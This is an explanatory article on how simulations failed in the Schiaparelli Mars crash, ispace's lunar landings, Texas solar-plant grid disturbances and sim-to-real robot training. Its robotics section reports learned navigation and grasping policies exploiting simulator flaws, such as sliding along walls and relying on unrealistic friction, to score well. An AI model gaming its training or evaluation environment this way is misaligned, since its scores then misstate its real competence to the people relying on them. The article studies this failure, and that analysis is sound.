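The engineers had expected the flag to stay set for only 15 milliseconds. The software added an error of 165 degrees in about a second, and at that very rough rate, 15 milliseconds would have added about 2.5 degrees. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had stayed set for only that long.

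Forty seconds after the parachute opened, the capsule dropped its front heat shield. The radar came on soon after and measured the distance to the ground correctly. To convert this distance to an altitude, the software multiplied it by the cosine of the tilt, which is negative for any angle above 90 degrees. With a tilt of 165 degrees, a reading of 3.7 kilometres becomes an altitude of about −3.6 kilometres.

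The software compared the radar with the inertial measurements, and for more than five seconds they did not match. It then started using the radar anyway, because its designers had reasoned that the module could not land without radar, but it also kept its wrong estimate of the module's orientation. The resulting altitude was far below the height at which the module should release its parachute, so the software released it immediately.

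The thrusters fired next, but for only 3 seconds instead of 30, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* (2017). The lander was programmed to switch them off once the sum of its potential and kinetic energy fell below a threshold. On Mars, a lander 3.6 kilometres underground would have a potential energy of about −13,000 joules per kilogram. Even at 150 metres per second, its kinetic energy would be only about 11,000 joules per kilogram, so the total was bound to be negative, and the engines stopped as soon as the control logic allowed. Schiaparelli fell freely from about 3.7 kilometres, switched on its surface systems while still in the air, and hit the ground at about 540 kilometres per hour.

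### What the simulations had assumed

No one can rehearse a whole Mars landing on Earth, so the project relied on a simulator that joined separate models of the atmosphere, the capsule, the parachute and the sensors. Tolker-Nielsen warns, "One mistake in any of the sub-models can ruin everything". The engineers simulated the descent many times with randomly varied inputs, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and used the spread of results to set their safety margins. NASA works the same way.

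The parachute model contained such a mistake. It made the parachute's position at the start of inflation depend on which way the capsule was pointing when it ejected the parachute. In NASA's experience, there is no such relation. The model also left out the canopy's sideways movements and the rapid changes in its area in supersonic flow. According to the inquiry, the changes in area alone could explain the fast rotation. Monte Carlo runs could not make up for these omissions, because they randomly vary only the quantities that the model contains.

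Before the flight, NASA's wind tunnel tests and earlier missions had shown violent parachute motion at similar speeds, and the project's own simulations had shown that Schiaparelli could rotate faster than 150 degrees per second. The engineers did not study the worst combinations of conditions around that result, and they made no plans for the gyroscopes saturating because they expected the rotation to stay below the limit. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later simulated Schiaparelli with its own, more detailed model, the rotation exceeded that limit in many runs.

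A drop test that the project had cancelled would not have helped, because it would have taken place below the speed of sound, and these forces become strong only above about 1.4 times that speed.

The model of the measurement unit was also wrong. The main contractor had written it, though the inquiry thought the supplier should have. Nobody measured how long the saturation flag stayed on when the unit was delivered, and nobody tested saturation afterwards. The test bench used a real unit only to check its wiring and the signs of its outputs, because there was no way to reproduce the motions of a descent for it. Complete landings were therefore tested before the flight only with a simulated unit. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* reports that simulations of the control system reproduced the failure once investigators gave them the wrong sensor data. Simulations could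 therefore have revealed the failure before launch if engineers had known which sensor data to use.

The inquiry found that the software performed as expected. It even reproduced a sign error from an incomplete requirement, which made no difference to the crash. Smith described this situation in 1985, when he argued that a program can be correct relative to a model and still fail.

### The check that Schiaparelli lacked

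Schiaparelli's software calculated a negative altitude while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. A rule that altitude cannot be negative could have caught the error, but the software had no such rule. Among the checks Tolker-Nielsen recommends are that altitude cannot change from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value in one second, and that a descending craft cannot accelerate downwards faster than gravity pulls it. The software also calculated that the capsule was upside down, which was impossible on the available evidence, because the radar would then have pointed at the sky, yet it was receiving echoes from the ground.

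Even if the software had detected the error, it would have needed a way to respond. The designers had planned only for radar faults and had treated the calculated orientation as perfect. The inquiry board believed that the software could have worked out the capsule's tilt from the radar readings, and that other control modes might then have landed it safely. That seems reasonable, but nobody had designed those modes, so it is hard to say how well they would have worked. The board also noted that the project had given up its backup electronics partway through for lack of money, and that pressure to meet the 2016 launch date had encouraged shortcuts in fault handling. Missing that date would have meant waiting 26 months for the next chance to launch.

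### How Hakuto-R rejected its true altitude

ispace's first lander began its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. According to ispace (2023), the measured altitude rose sharply as the craft passed over a cliff about 3 kilometres high, the rim of a crater. The reading was correct, because the ground had dropped away. But it differed from the altitude the software expected by more than the filter allowed, so the software classified the sensor as faulty and blocked its readings from then on. ispace had included this filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor broke.

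*Private Japanese moon lander crashed after being confused by a crater* explains that from then on, the computer relied on a calculation that started from the expected altitude. The lander slowed to less than one metre per second and turned upright, as planned for the last moments before touchdown, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. At that speed it would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the surface. It kept descending slowly until its fuel ran out and then fell. In lunar gravity, a fall from 5 kilometres takes about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 125 metres per second.

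The cliff accounts for only 3 of the 5 kilometres. ispace's statement does not explain the other 2, though an altitude estimate usually drifts once it stops receiving corrections.

The filter was a reasonable design for ispace's original landing site. Jatan Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports from the company's briefing that engineers had tested extensively for Lacus Somniorum, a plain they chose two months before the final design review in February 2021. They switched to a site inside the crater Atlas only about a month before the launch in December 2022. The switch took the software outside its domain of validity, even though the code had not changed. The simulator used real terrain data, so it would probably have exposed the problem if the engineers had run enough descents over the new route. ispace acknowledged that its simulations had not adequately included the terrain along the flight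 path.

### A worked example of a filter that discards the truth

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a filter like this can go wrong. A lander starts with a correct altitude estimate of 9,000 metres and descends 200 metres between readings. The filter discards any reading more than 500 metres from its prediction, and otherwise moves its estimate halfway towards the reading (K = 0.5). Between the second and third readings, the lander crosses a cliff and the ground below it drops by 3,000 metres.

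| Reading number | True altitude (m) | Sensor reading (m) | Prediction (m) | Gap (m) | Result | New estimate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,800 | 8,860 | 8,800 | +60 | Accepted | 8,830 |
| 2 | 8,600 | 8,570 | 8,630 | −60 | Accepted | 8,600 |
| 3 | 11,400 | 11,440 | 8,400 | +3,040 | Rejected | 8,400 |
| 4 | 11,200 | 11,170 | 8,200 | +2,970 | Rejected | 8,200 |
| 5 | 11,000 | 11,020 | 8,000 | +3,020 | Rejected | 8,000 |
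| 45 | 3,000 | 2,980 | 0 | +2,980 | Rejected | 0 |

After the cliff, the sensor is as accurate as before, but the filter rejects every reading because each new prediction starts from the previous wrong estimate. By the 45th reading, the calculated altitude is zero, but the lander is still 3,000 metres up.

A Kalman filter can widen its limit the longer it goes without an accepted reading, because its prediction becomes less certain. If the limit is five standard deviations of the expected gap, and the standard deviation at the cliff is 100 metres, the limit starts at 500 metres. Each rejection adds 2,500 square metres to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. By the 45th reading the limit has grown to about 1,700 metres, which is still too small. The filter would need about 140 rejections in a row before it accepted a correct reading, but the calculated altitude reaches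 zero after 42. The limit grows too slowly because it allows only for drift in the motion sensors, while the actual error comes from the filter's assumption that the ground is flat.

The filter doesn't use the pattern in the readings it rejects. They fall by 270 metres and then by 150, close to the 200 that the craft really descends each time. A broken sensor might produce random numbers or repeat the same one, but it is unlikely to follow the descent this well. A better filter could check whether several rejected readings agree with each other and with the craft's motion, and if so, restart its estimate from them. However, a sensor with a constant error of 3,000 metres would produce the same pattern, so the filter would need a terrain map or a second kind of sensor to distinguish that error from correct readings.

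### Accepting the impossible and rejecting the true

Schiaparelli's software accepted an impossible altitude, while Hakuto-R's rejected a correct one. Both programs detected a real disagreement between the range finder and the state estimate, and both sets of designers had decided in advance that such a disagreement would mean the range finder was wrong.

Swapping the two landers' rules would have helped only Hakuto-R. If it had gone back to using its laser after five seconds, as Schiaparelli did with its radar, it would have had roughly the right altitude with time to spare. Schiaparelli could not have landed if it had blocked its radar permanently. An AI agent also has to judge whether to trust an unexpected result from a tool. If it treats every surprise as a fault in the tool, it will end up relying only on its own predictions, as Hakuto-R did.

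Physical limits can help judge between the two sources because they don't depend on either. Schiaparelli calculated a negative altitude, which is impossible, so something in the calculation had to be wrong. Hakuto-R's estimate of zero was possible, but a craft at zero altitude can't keep descending for minutes without touching the surface. A check for this would have caught the error only late in the descent, and it isn't clear that the lander still had enough fuel to travel the remaining 5 kilometres safely.

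### The 2025 landing

ispace modified the software for its second lander, Resilience. Its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, also said that the company had "carefully selected how to approach the landing site", as quoted in Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again*. The target was in Mare Frigoris, which LROC's *HAKUTO-R Venture Moon Mission 2 Landing Site* describes as a volcanic region crossed by ridges. This time ispace settled on the site well ahead of the flight. *Japan's ispace will launch its 2nd lunar lander to the moon* reports that the company had already decided by September 2024, four months before the launch.

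Resilience crashed on 6 June 2025 because its laser range finder started giving valid readings too late. *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* (Sookdeo, 2025) reports that the instrument supplied no altitude until the craft was less than half a mile up. According to Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing*, contact ended at 193 metres, when the lander was still moving at 42 metres per second and was less than five seconds from the ground.

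ispace (2025) attributed the crash to the range finder's hardware and ruled out the guidance software, the engines and the power supply. Its engineers found no sign that anyone had installed the sensor at the wrong angle or that the lander had been tilted during the descent. They concluded that the sensor had probably either deteriorated during the flight or never performed as well as expected. The model was flying for the first time, Payload adds, because the supplier of the earlier one had stopped making it. The remaining candidates, listed in *Private Japanese moon lander crashed due to laser errors, ispace says*, included a surface that reflected less light than expected, low laser power, poor performance at high speed and damage from radiation.

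Company officials also said that the software fixes had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). The flight is weak evidence for that, at least for the filter. The lander had no valid altitude readings for most of the descent, so the new software had little opportunity to accept or reject any, and the route did not lead into a deep crater like Atlas.

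ispace's *External Review Task Force Delivers Report Following Conclusion of HAKUTO-R Mission 2* (2026) lists seven recommendations from a review group of outside experts and company staff. They include a better process for choosing suppliers, more resources for testing, and better detection of faults and recovery from them. The Schiaparelli inquiry had asked for similar work on faults nine years earlier. The group also recommended terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander finds its position by comparing images of the ground with a stored map, and ispace plans to install such a system. On the first mission, it could have shown that the craft was crossing a crater rim, and on the second it could have provided a position while the laser gave no valid readings. The system will need an accurate map of the whole route, including any landing site chosen late.

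## Solar plants that disconnected when grid models said they would not

ispace could run its lander's software in a simulator before the flight. A power grid operator has to predict the behaviour of plants that other companies built, from models those companies supply. In May 2021 and June 2022, short circuits near Odessa in west Texas caused solar plants to cut their output, some of them 200 miles away. Before the first of these events, the operator had simulated faults of the same kind without finding any such loss.

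### How a plant gets permission to connect

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that covers most of the state. A company that wants to connect a solar plant to it must supply a model of the plant. Engineers add it to their model of the grid and simulate faults, which are short circuits caused by things such as lightning and failed equipment. These studies are grid operators' best opportunity to demand changes to a plant, because they have little power over it once its owner has signed the connection agreement.

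Planners want to know whether the plant will ride through a fault, which means staying connected while the voltage dips and then returning to its earlier output within about a second. Faults are routine, and switches usually isolate the damaged equipment within a few hundredths of a second, after which the voltage elsewhere recovers. If healthy plants also shut down, the grid loses far more power than from the fault alone, generation falls short of demand, and the frequency drops below its normal 60 cycles per second.

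The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards. In 2021, its standard PRC-024 defined a "no trip zone", a range of voltages and durations within which a plant's voltage protection must not disconnect the plant. The standard applied to the voltage where the plant meets the grid.

### The fault of May 2021

*Odessa Disturbance* (2021), a joint investigation by NERC and its regional body, Texas RE, describes a fault on the morning of 9 May. A surge arrester failed while a gas-fired plant was starting up for a test, and one of the line's three phases short-circuited to the ground. A breaker cleared the fault within three cycles, or 50 milliseconds. The voltage nearby had fallen to 72 percent of normal and recovered almost at once.

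The gas plant lost 192 megawatts (MW). Solar plants lost 1,112 MW, about a quarter of all the solar power on the Texas grid at that moment, and wind plants lost 36 MW. The solar and wind plants' own controls and protection had reduced their output, and the breaker had not cut off any of them.

| Solar plants | Output lost (MW) | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| G and H | 239 | Inverters lost track of the grid's timing |
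| I and J | 205 | Inverters measured a voltage peak above 130% of normal |
| K and L | 153 | Inverters paused at low voltage, then a plant controller slowed their recovery |
| B | 150 | Inverters lost track of the grid's timing |
| M | 147 | Breakers inside the plant opened at 120% of normal voltage |
| C and D | 64 | Inverters measured a voltage above 125% of normal |
| F | 48 | Inverters recorded a low frequency that the grid did not have |
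| A | 28 | Unknown |
| N and O | 23 | Unknown |
| E | 21 | A relay measured a low frequency and opened a breaker |
| Others | 34 | Not analysed |

### How the inverters shut themselves down

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter turns into alternating current with fast electronic switches. The switches must stay synchronized with the grid's voltage wave, which the inverter tracks using a calculation called a phase-locked loop. A fault can shift the wave's timing abruptly, and the inverters at plants B, G and H shut down when the shift exceeded a limit of about 10 degrees. A full 360-degree cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds, so that limit is less than half a millisecond. According to NERC's guidelines, the loop can resynchronize within a couple of cycles, but these inverters waited five minutes before restarting.

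At plants I and J, the inverters' response to the fault caused the shutdown. When the voltage dropped, they supplied reactive current, which is out of step with the voltage wave and raises the voltage without delivering energy. They continued briefly after the fault had cleared, which pushed the voltage at their terminals above their shutdown limit of 130 percent. The manufacturer had fixed that limit in the inverters, so plant staff could not change it. Where the plants met the grid, the voltage reached only about 108 percent, well inside the no-trip zone.

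Poor coordination between controllers also reduced output at some sites. After a programmed pause of 100 milliseconds, plant M's inverters resumed following their last instruction, which was to supply reactive current. By then the voltage was high, and the extra current raised it until every feeder breaker in the plant opened. At K and L, the inverters alone could have recovered within about half a second, but a plant controller applied the slow ramp meant for ordinary changes in output, so full recovery took nearly 18 minutes.

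At plant E, a relay measured 56.9 cycles per second over a three-cycle window and opened its breaker immediately, because its owner had set a limit of 57.5 with no delay. The grid's actual frequency never fell below 59.8. The relay's manufacturer recommends waiting at least five cycles.

Several owners told the investigators that their plants had "operated as designed". That was often true, and Schiaparelli's software had also operated as designed. Many owners did not know that their inverters had reacted to the fault until ERCOT asked about it.

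### Why the usual planning model could not show most of this

Planners mostly rely on positive sequence simulation, which represents the voltage by the size and angle of an ideal sine wave. It treats the line's three phases as one balanced set, although the Odessa fault directly affected only one of them. The method works well for conventional generators, whose heavy rotors respond over many cycles, and it is fast enough to simulate a whole grid. It typically advances a quarter of a cycle at a time, but shorter steps would not help much because the model has no variable for the shape of the wave.

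An invented example shows how much this can hide. Suppose a voltage wave is normal except for one millisecond at its crest, when it jumps to 135 percent of the usual peak. An inverter that checks the instantaneous voltage against a limit of 130 percent will shut down. Engineers usually measure alternating voltage by its root mean square, an average taken over a whole cycle:

√[(0.500 + 0.050) / 0.500] ≈ 1.05

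The squared voltage averages 0.500 over a normal cycle, and the spike adds 0.050. The root-mean-square voltage, which is the square root of this average, therefore rises by only about 5 percent, and no planner would expect a rise that small to disconnect anything.

NERC and Texas RE list nine causes of solar plants disconnecting in this and earlier events. Positive sequence simulation can accurately represent only one of them, a direct response to a jump in the voltage angle. The causes it cannot represent account for 874 of the 1,112 MW lost in May. An AI controller trained in such a simulation would never encounter these shutdowns.

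### Missing functions, wrong settings and later changes

Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage wave itself, phase by phase, in much smaller time steps. It can represent eight of the nine causes. The exception is the false frequency reading at plant E's relay, because EMT programs contain very few models of protective relays.

ERCOT already had electromagnetic transient (EMT) models, a more detailed kind, for 15 of the 18 affected solar plants. When its staff simulated high voltages and sudden changes in phase angle, the models of several plants, including EMT models, did not reproduce the shutdowns. These models seemed to lack the protection functions that had shut down the real plants. ERCOT had required EMT models since 2016 but had not validated them, and its stricter checks of 2020 and 2021 applied only to newly connecting plants.

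The investigators distinguish a model's fidelity (whether it includes the functions that matter) from its quality (whether its parameters match the installed equipment). An EMT model that omits the 130 percent limit lacks fidelity, and one that sets the limit at 140 percent has poor quality. Both faults can occur in any type of simulation, and a planner can correct them without replacing the method.

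The limits of positive sequence models explain only part of the loss at Odessa. The investigators said that planners should have found the slow recovery at plants K and L in the usual studies, and that a dynamic simulation should have revealed plant M's badly timed reactive current, even if it could not show exactly when the breakers opened.

A model can also become wrong after its owner submits it, if somebody changes a setting at the plant. In June 2021 the operator of G and H worked with the manufacturer to switch off the timing protection in all 83 inverters. The change was an improvement, but it made any model on file that included the protection out of date. None of the causes identified for the May event at Odessa was a setting changed after submission, so that event provides little evidence of how often this happens. ERCOT's rules of March 2021 required owners of new plants to verify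 that adjustable settings in the field matched the model.

### The same plants a year later

On 4 June 2022 another surge arrester failed in the Odessa area. ERCOT's *Odessa Disturbance 2* (2022) gives preliminary figures of 1,709 MW of generation lost from 14 solar facilities and 851 MW from thermal plants. Frequency fell to 59.7 cycles per second and took 80 seconds to recover, with help from large customers who had agreed to cut their demand in an emergency. According to NERC's *Odessa Disturbance Illustrates Need for Immediate Industry Action on Inverter-Based Resources* (2022), the combined loss nearly exceeded the largest loss that planners require the Texas grid to withstand.

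Several plants lost about as much power in 2022 as in 2021. ERCOT (2022) put the loss at plant M at 147 MW in both years. Plants I and J lost 205 MW in 2021 and 196 MW in 2022, and K and L lost 153 MW and then 131 MW. Most owners had told the investigators in 2021 that they planned no changes. Five plants for which ERCOT gives no 2021 loss lost another 645 MW in 2022. ERCOT lists no 2022 loss for G and H, whose operator had switched off the timing protection. That change may have worked, but the figures do not show whether the two plants were running at the time.

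ERCOT (2022) lists three earlier failures of this kind in California, with losses of 1,200 MW in 2016, 900 MW in 2017 and 1,200 MW in 2020. NERC sent alerts to the industry after the first two and published voluntary guidelines in 2018 and 2019. Most of the plant owners at Odessa knew about the guidelines but did not follow them.

### From guidelines to binding rules

PRC-024 was binding, but auditors checked owners' documents, not how plants behaved during faults. An owner could pass by showing that a plant's voltage and frequency settings lay outside the no-trip zone. Some owners also set their protection exactly on the zone's boundary because they thought the standard required a plant to disconnect beyond it, when the standard only permitted this. Some of these owners could not tell investigators what equipment the settings protected.

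In October 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to write new standards for solar, wind and battery plants (Order No. 901). In May 2025 NERC issued an alert at its highest level, listing essential actions on the performance and modelling of these plants. During 2025 the commission approved standards that require owners to record disturbances, investigate unexpected losses of output and keep plants connected through faults. The standard on staying connected covers how a plant operates as well as its protection settings, but it allows exemptions for existing plants whose hardware cannot comply.

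Order No. 901 put the rules on models later in its schedule, giving NERC until November 2025 to submit standards for sharing and validating models, and until November 2026 to submit those for planning and operating studies. This sequence makes some sense because planners need recordings before they can validate a model, but it also means that owners have connected many plants based on models that nobody has compared with a real fault.

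### A voltage that the grid operator did not see

On 28 April 2025, a cascade of rising voltages and disconnecting generators blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. An expert panel convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, published its factual report that October. The first large disconnection happened at a transformer near Granada that connected several renewable plants to the transmission grid. The transformer's protection disconnected it because voltage was high on the plants' side, while voltage on the transmission side was still within the permitted range.

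An operator who knew only the transmission voltage would have expected those plants to stay connected. Voltages inside and outside a plant also differed at Odessa, but only for milliseconds. In Spain the voltage stayed high for much longer, so ordinary planning simulations could have represented it if they had correctly modeled the transformer and its protection settings.

### What detailed models and recordings cost

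NERC and Texas RE recommended an EMT study for every new inverter-based plant and a simulation of the whole Texas grid that could reproduce the 2021 events. They acknowledged that simulating the whole grid would be a major undertaking and might need better software and more staff. An EMT program that advances 50 microseconds at a time takes about 80 steps for each quarter-cycle step of the usual method, and at each one it has to calculate all three phases and the fast controls of every inverter. Planners can save effort by simulating one area in detail and the rest of the grid more simply, but they then have to decide in advance how far a fault's effects will spread. At Odessa, those effects reached plants more than 200 miles away.

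Data may be harder to obtain than computing power. Only the manufacturer knows the protection code inside an inverter, so the investigators wanted models that run the real code. Owners have had great difficulty getting acceptable validations from manufacturers, especially for older plants. One manufacturer, whose inverters were involved in the smallest share of the May losses, had already left the market for large plants.

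Engineers can use field recordings to check a plant's model without relying on the manufacturer's description. They feed the voltage recorded during a fault into the model and compare the calculated output with the measured output. This works only if the recorder was in the right place and fast enough. At Odessa, only one facility could supply waveforms from individual inverters that had shut down. Modern inverters can record these waveforms, but by default they don't do so for "minor" events such as overvoltage, and most owners never turn the feature on.

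Comparing a model with a recorded fault tests only the protection that the fault triggered, even if the match is good. During the May fault, inverters at one Texas facility shut down because they lost track of the grid's timing. The facility was updating its inverters between that fault and a smaller one on 26 June 2021, when they shut down because of excess current. A comparison with the May recording would not have tested the limit on current.

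## Robots trained in simulators

Grid planners use simulation to predict how a solar plant will behave. Robot developers also use it to train a robot's control software before running it on the machine. This adds a risk that the software will learn behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong, since training reinforces whatever scores well in the simulation.

Practice shapes the robot's policy, the rule it uses to choose its next action. In reinforcement learning, the policy starts more or less random. A program gives a numerical reward for results the developers want, such as distance walked without falling, and adjusts the policy to increase the reward.

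Learning by trial and error takes a huge number of attempts. A physical robot makes them one at a time, needs someone to pick up whatever it drops, and can damage itself or hurt a person before it has learned much. A graphics processor can run thousands of simulated robots at once. At normal speed, 4,000 of them gather about five and a half months of experience in an hour.

The reality gap, or sim-to-real gap, is the loss of performance when a policy developed in simulation runs on a physical machine. If a policy picks up a cup in 90 percent of simulated attempts and 70 percent of real ones, the gap is 20 percentage points. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls this loss the "performance gap" and uses "reality gap" for the underlying differences between the simulator and the world. A policy may do well despite large differences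 if it doesn't depend on them. A policy that drops every cup in both settings has no performance gap, so a small gap doesn't always mean the policy works.

### Where simulators and robots differ

Contact between objects is one of the hardest things to simulate. Most robot simulators treat objects as perfectly rigid and calculate the forces between them at a few points. Real fingertips flatten under pressure, friction changes with speed, and surfaces can alternate between sticking and slipping. A policy trained only in such a simulator may grip a real object in a way that lets it slide out of the hand.

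Simulated motors usually deliver the commanded force at once. Real motors take time to respond, their gears have some play, and they weaken when the battery voltage drops. Several layers of electronics between the policy and the motor also filter and limit the commands. Manufacturers often restrict access to the code that runs on these electronics, as they do with the protection code in solar inverters. If the simulator leaves out the delays, the trained policy can make the robot overshoot or shake.

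Simulators often represent the errors of cameras and other sensors as random noise of a fixed size. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, real errors depend on distance, lighting, temperature and the surface in view, and successive errors tend to be similar. Averaging several readings therefore helps less than it does in the simulator. Depth cameras also lose data at the edges of objects, where a robot often needs to put its fingers.

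Simulators simplify shapes too, because checking two detailed surfaces for collisions is slow. If a simulator replaces a mug with a solid shape that has no hollows, the gap inside the handle disappears, and the policy can't learn to put a finger through it. The robot's body also differs from the simulated one, since parts vary slightly when they leave the factory and wear down with use.

### The simulated robots that slid along walls

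In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) at Facebook and Georgia Tech measured how much such differences matter for navigation. They asked whether a policy that beat another in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces used for a public competition in 2019, would also beat it on a robot.

The researchers used a LoCoBot, a wheeled robot about 60 centimetres tall with a camera. They set up obstacles in a lab, scanned it in three dimensions to make a replica in the Habitat simulator, and tested nine navigation policies in both the lab and the replica. The robot was given the direction and distance of a goal, and could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal in no more than 200 steps. To judge success in the lab, the researchers replaced the robot's arm with a laser scanner that located the robot to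 within about 7 centimetres on average.

They summarised the results with the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC), which is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores:

SRCC = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ is the success rate of policy i in simulation, yᵢ is its success rate on the robot, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the policies. An SRCC near 1 means that policies that do better in simulation also tend to do better on the robot, and an SRCC near 0 means that results in simulation are almost no help in predicting results on the robot. A drop in success rate that is the same for every policy does not change the SRCC. If three policies succeed in 60, 70 and 80 percent of simulated runs and in 30, 40 and 50 percent of real ones, the SRCC is exactly 1, even though each policy's success rate is 30 percentage points lower on the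 robot.

With the competition's settings, the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient (SRCC) for success was 0.18, mainly because of how the simulator handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it and kept going, whereas a real LoCoBot stops on contact. Some of the trained policies learned to use this sliding to get around obstacles, and they cut corners so closely that their paths were shorter than the shortest possible route. This is an example of model exploitation, in which an optimiser selects actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them.

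After the researchers changed the simulator, mainly by turning sliding off, the SRCC rose to 0.844. They also ranked the nine policies by a score that combines success with path length. Of the 36 possible pairs of policies, nine came out in the opposite order on the robot under the old settings, compared with five under the new ones.

Nine policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives 95% intervals of about −0.55 to 0.75 for the first figure and 0.41 to 0.97 for the second. The second figure is closer to calibration than to a test on new data, because the team searched for the settings that gave the highest correlation. The explanation is more convincing than the numbers alone, because the researchers could see the policies sliding. *Out of the Box* (2021) reports the same fault from another group's work with a LoCoBot, which tended to get stuck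 when it tried to slide along real walls.

A real LoCoBot never moves exactly as commanded, and the team had a model of these errors based on measurements of the robot. Yet in the plots that Kadian and colleagues show for the correlations of 0.18 and 0.844, the simulated robot moves perfectly. Removing an error that the policies exploited improved the simulator's predictions, even though its robot still moved unrealistically well.

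### Measuring the robot

Developers have several ways to reduce the reality gap, and a simple example helps to compare them. A robot lifts a cup that weighs 5 newtons, about half a kilogram, between two fingers. The friction from each finger is at most the friction coefficient μ times the grip force, so the cup stays up only if

2 × μ × grip force ≥ 5 newtons

If a simulator sets the coefficient of friction between a robot's fingers and a cup at 0.8, a grip of just over 3.1 newtons per finger is enough to hold the cup. If the real coefficient is 0.4, the robot needs 6.25 newtons per finger. A policy that learned in simulation to squeeze no harder than necessary will drop the real cup.

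In system identification, engineers record the robot's movements, replay the same commands in the simulator, and change the simulator's parameters until the two motions agree. Like other forms of calibration, this relies on the equations having the right form and the recordings covering the conditions the robot will meet. The motions can also agree when the parameters are wrong. Suppose the engineers slowly tighten the grip and the cup stops slipping at 6.25 newtons. A cup twice as heavy with a μ of 0.8 would give the same result. A robot trained with the heavier cup would grip correctly but lift too hard, much as the groundwater model with two doubled numbers had the correct water levels but the wrong flow.

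The simulator parameters that fit best aren't always the best for control. Aljalbout and colleagues describe experiments in which a controller performed better with parameters chosen for its performance than with the most likely estimate of the real ones. Parameters chosen this way suit a single task but may mislead anyone who uses them for a different one.

If a simulator's equations are wrong, no choice of parameters will fix them. Developers can instead train a neural network on the differences between simulated and recorded motion, and add its corrections to the simulator. They can also replace the simulator's ideal motor with a network trained on recordings of how a real motor responds to many commands, including its delays and the play in its gears. Such a network is reliable only for commands similar to those recorded, and a policy that is still learning may send very different ones.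 The recordings also become out of date as the gears wear.

### Training for many possible worlds

Domain randomisation lets developers train a robot without measuring everything the simulator models. They choose a range for each uncertain quantity, such as friction, weight, delay or lighting, and draw new values for every practice attempt. They hope the real world will resemble one more variation.

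If the friction coefficient μ varies from 0.3 to 1.0, a fixed grip of 8.3 newtons holds every cup in that range, including the real one, whose friction nobody has measured. But if the real cup is paper and collapses at 7 newtons, this grip crushes it, although 6.25 newtons would have held it. A policy that can detect the cup slipping could start with a gentle grip and tighten it until the slipping stops, in effect measuring the friction.

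OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019, is the best-known example of this method. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, the training program widened the ranges automatically as the policy became successful, instead of using ranges fixed in advance. This makes training easier at the start, and people don't have to guess how much variation a policy can handle, but it does not ensure that the final ranges include the real hand's properties.

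Domain randomisation can't help with a quantity that nobody thought to vary, and the same was true of the random variation in Schiaparelli's descent simulations. Varying the floor's friction in Habitat would not have stopped the policies from sliding if every variation still allowed it.

### Learning from real failures

After training a policy in simulation, developers can also continue training it on the physical robot. They let it attempt the real task, score the results, and adjust it in small steps. This corrects errors the policy learned from the simulator, but it requires a robot that can fail safely and a reliable way to tell whether each attempt succeeded. With only a few dozen attempts, the policy may also learn the peculiarities of one table and one camera position.

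*Fail2Progress* (Huang, Alvina and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for robots that predict the result of each action before taking it. Suppose a robot predicts that a push will put a box against a wall, and the box ends up somewhere else. The robot rebuilds the scene in a simulator and repeats the push. If the simulated box also misses the wall, the simulator is right, and the robot can practise on many simulated variations of the failure. If the simulated box reaches the wall, the simulator is wrong, and more practice in it could reinforce the mistake. The method deals only with the first case.

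### Recent tests on physical robots

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2025), by ByteDance's research group Seed, describes a five-fingered hand that learned entirely in simulation to grip objects with a chosen force and to turn a cube. The hand had 12 motors and 600 touch sensors but could not measure the force at its joints. The researchers pressed on the fingertips and found that the contact force was proportional to the motor current in the real hand and to the motors' turning force in the simulated hand. They could therefore convert the real current readings into the signal the policy was trained on.

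They also randomised the simulated motors. Each motor had a dead zone in which small commands did nothing, and its maximum force fell steadily with speed, so at half its top speed it could deliver only half its full force. The exact values changed with every practice attempt.

The researchers report that policies often exploit unrealistic friction, for example by learning to hold objects in a precarious two-finger pinch. They therefore turned the hand palm up and dropped objects into it, which encouraged the policy to close all of the hand's fingers around them.

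In the cube task, each policy ran ten times on the real hand, and its score was the number of quarter turns it made in a row. The best policy averaged 25.1, with runs ranging from 8 to 55. If every turn carried the same risk of failure, that average would mean a success rate of about 96 percent per turn. A policy without touch information averaged only 1.1 turns. The paper gives no success rate for the same task in simulation, so the size of the gap between simulated and real performance is unknown. It attributes much of the hand's stability to the motor randomisation, but the experiments compared different rewards and sensor inputs, so they do not isolate the effect of randomisation.

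In *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2*, Chua, Scicluna and Paul (2026) used Spot, Boston Dynamics's four-legged robot, to search a university floor for objects such as fridges, backpacks and whiteboard markers. Spot found the object in 30 of 66 trials, or 45.5 percent, compared with 53.9 percent for the same search method in an earlier simulated study.

The difference of 8.4 points is not a reliable measure of the reality gap. With 66 trials, the 95% interval for the real success rate runs from about 34 to 57 percent, which includes the simulated figure. The simulated tests also took place in other buildings and used only large and medium objects. Without the small objects, Spot succeeded in 25 of 48 real trials, or 52 percent.

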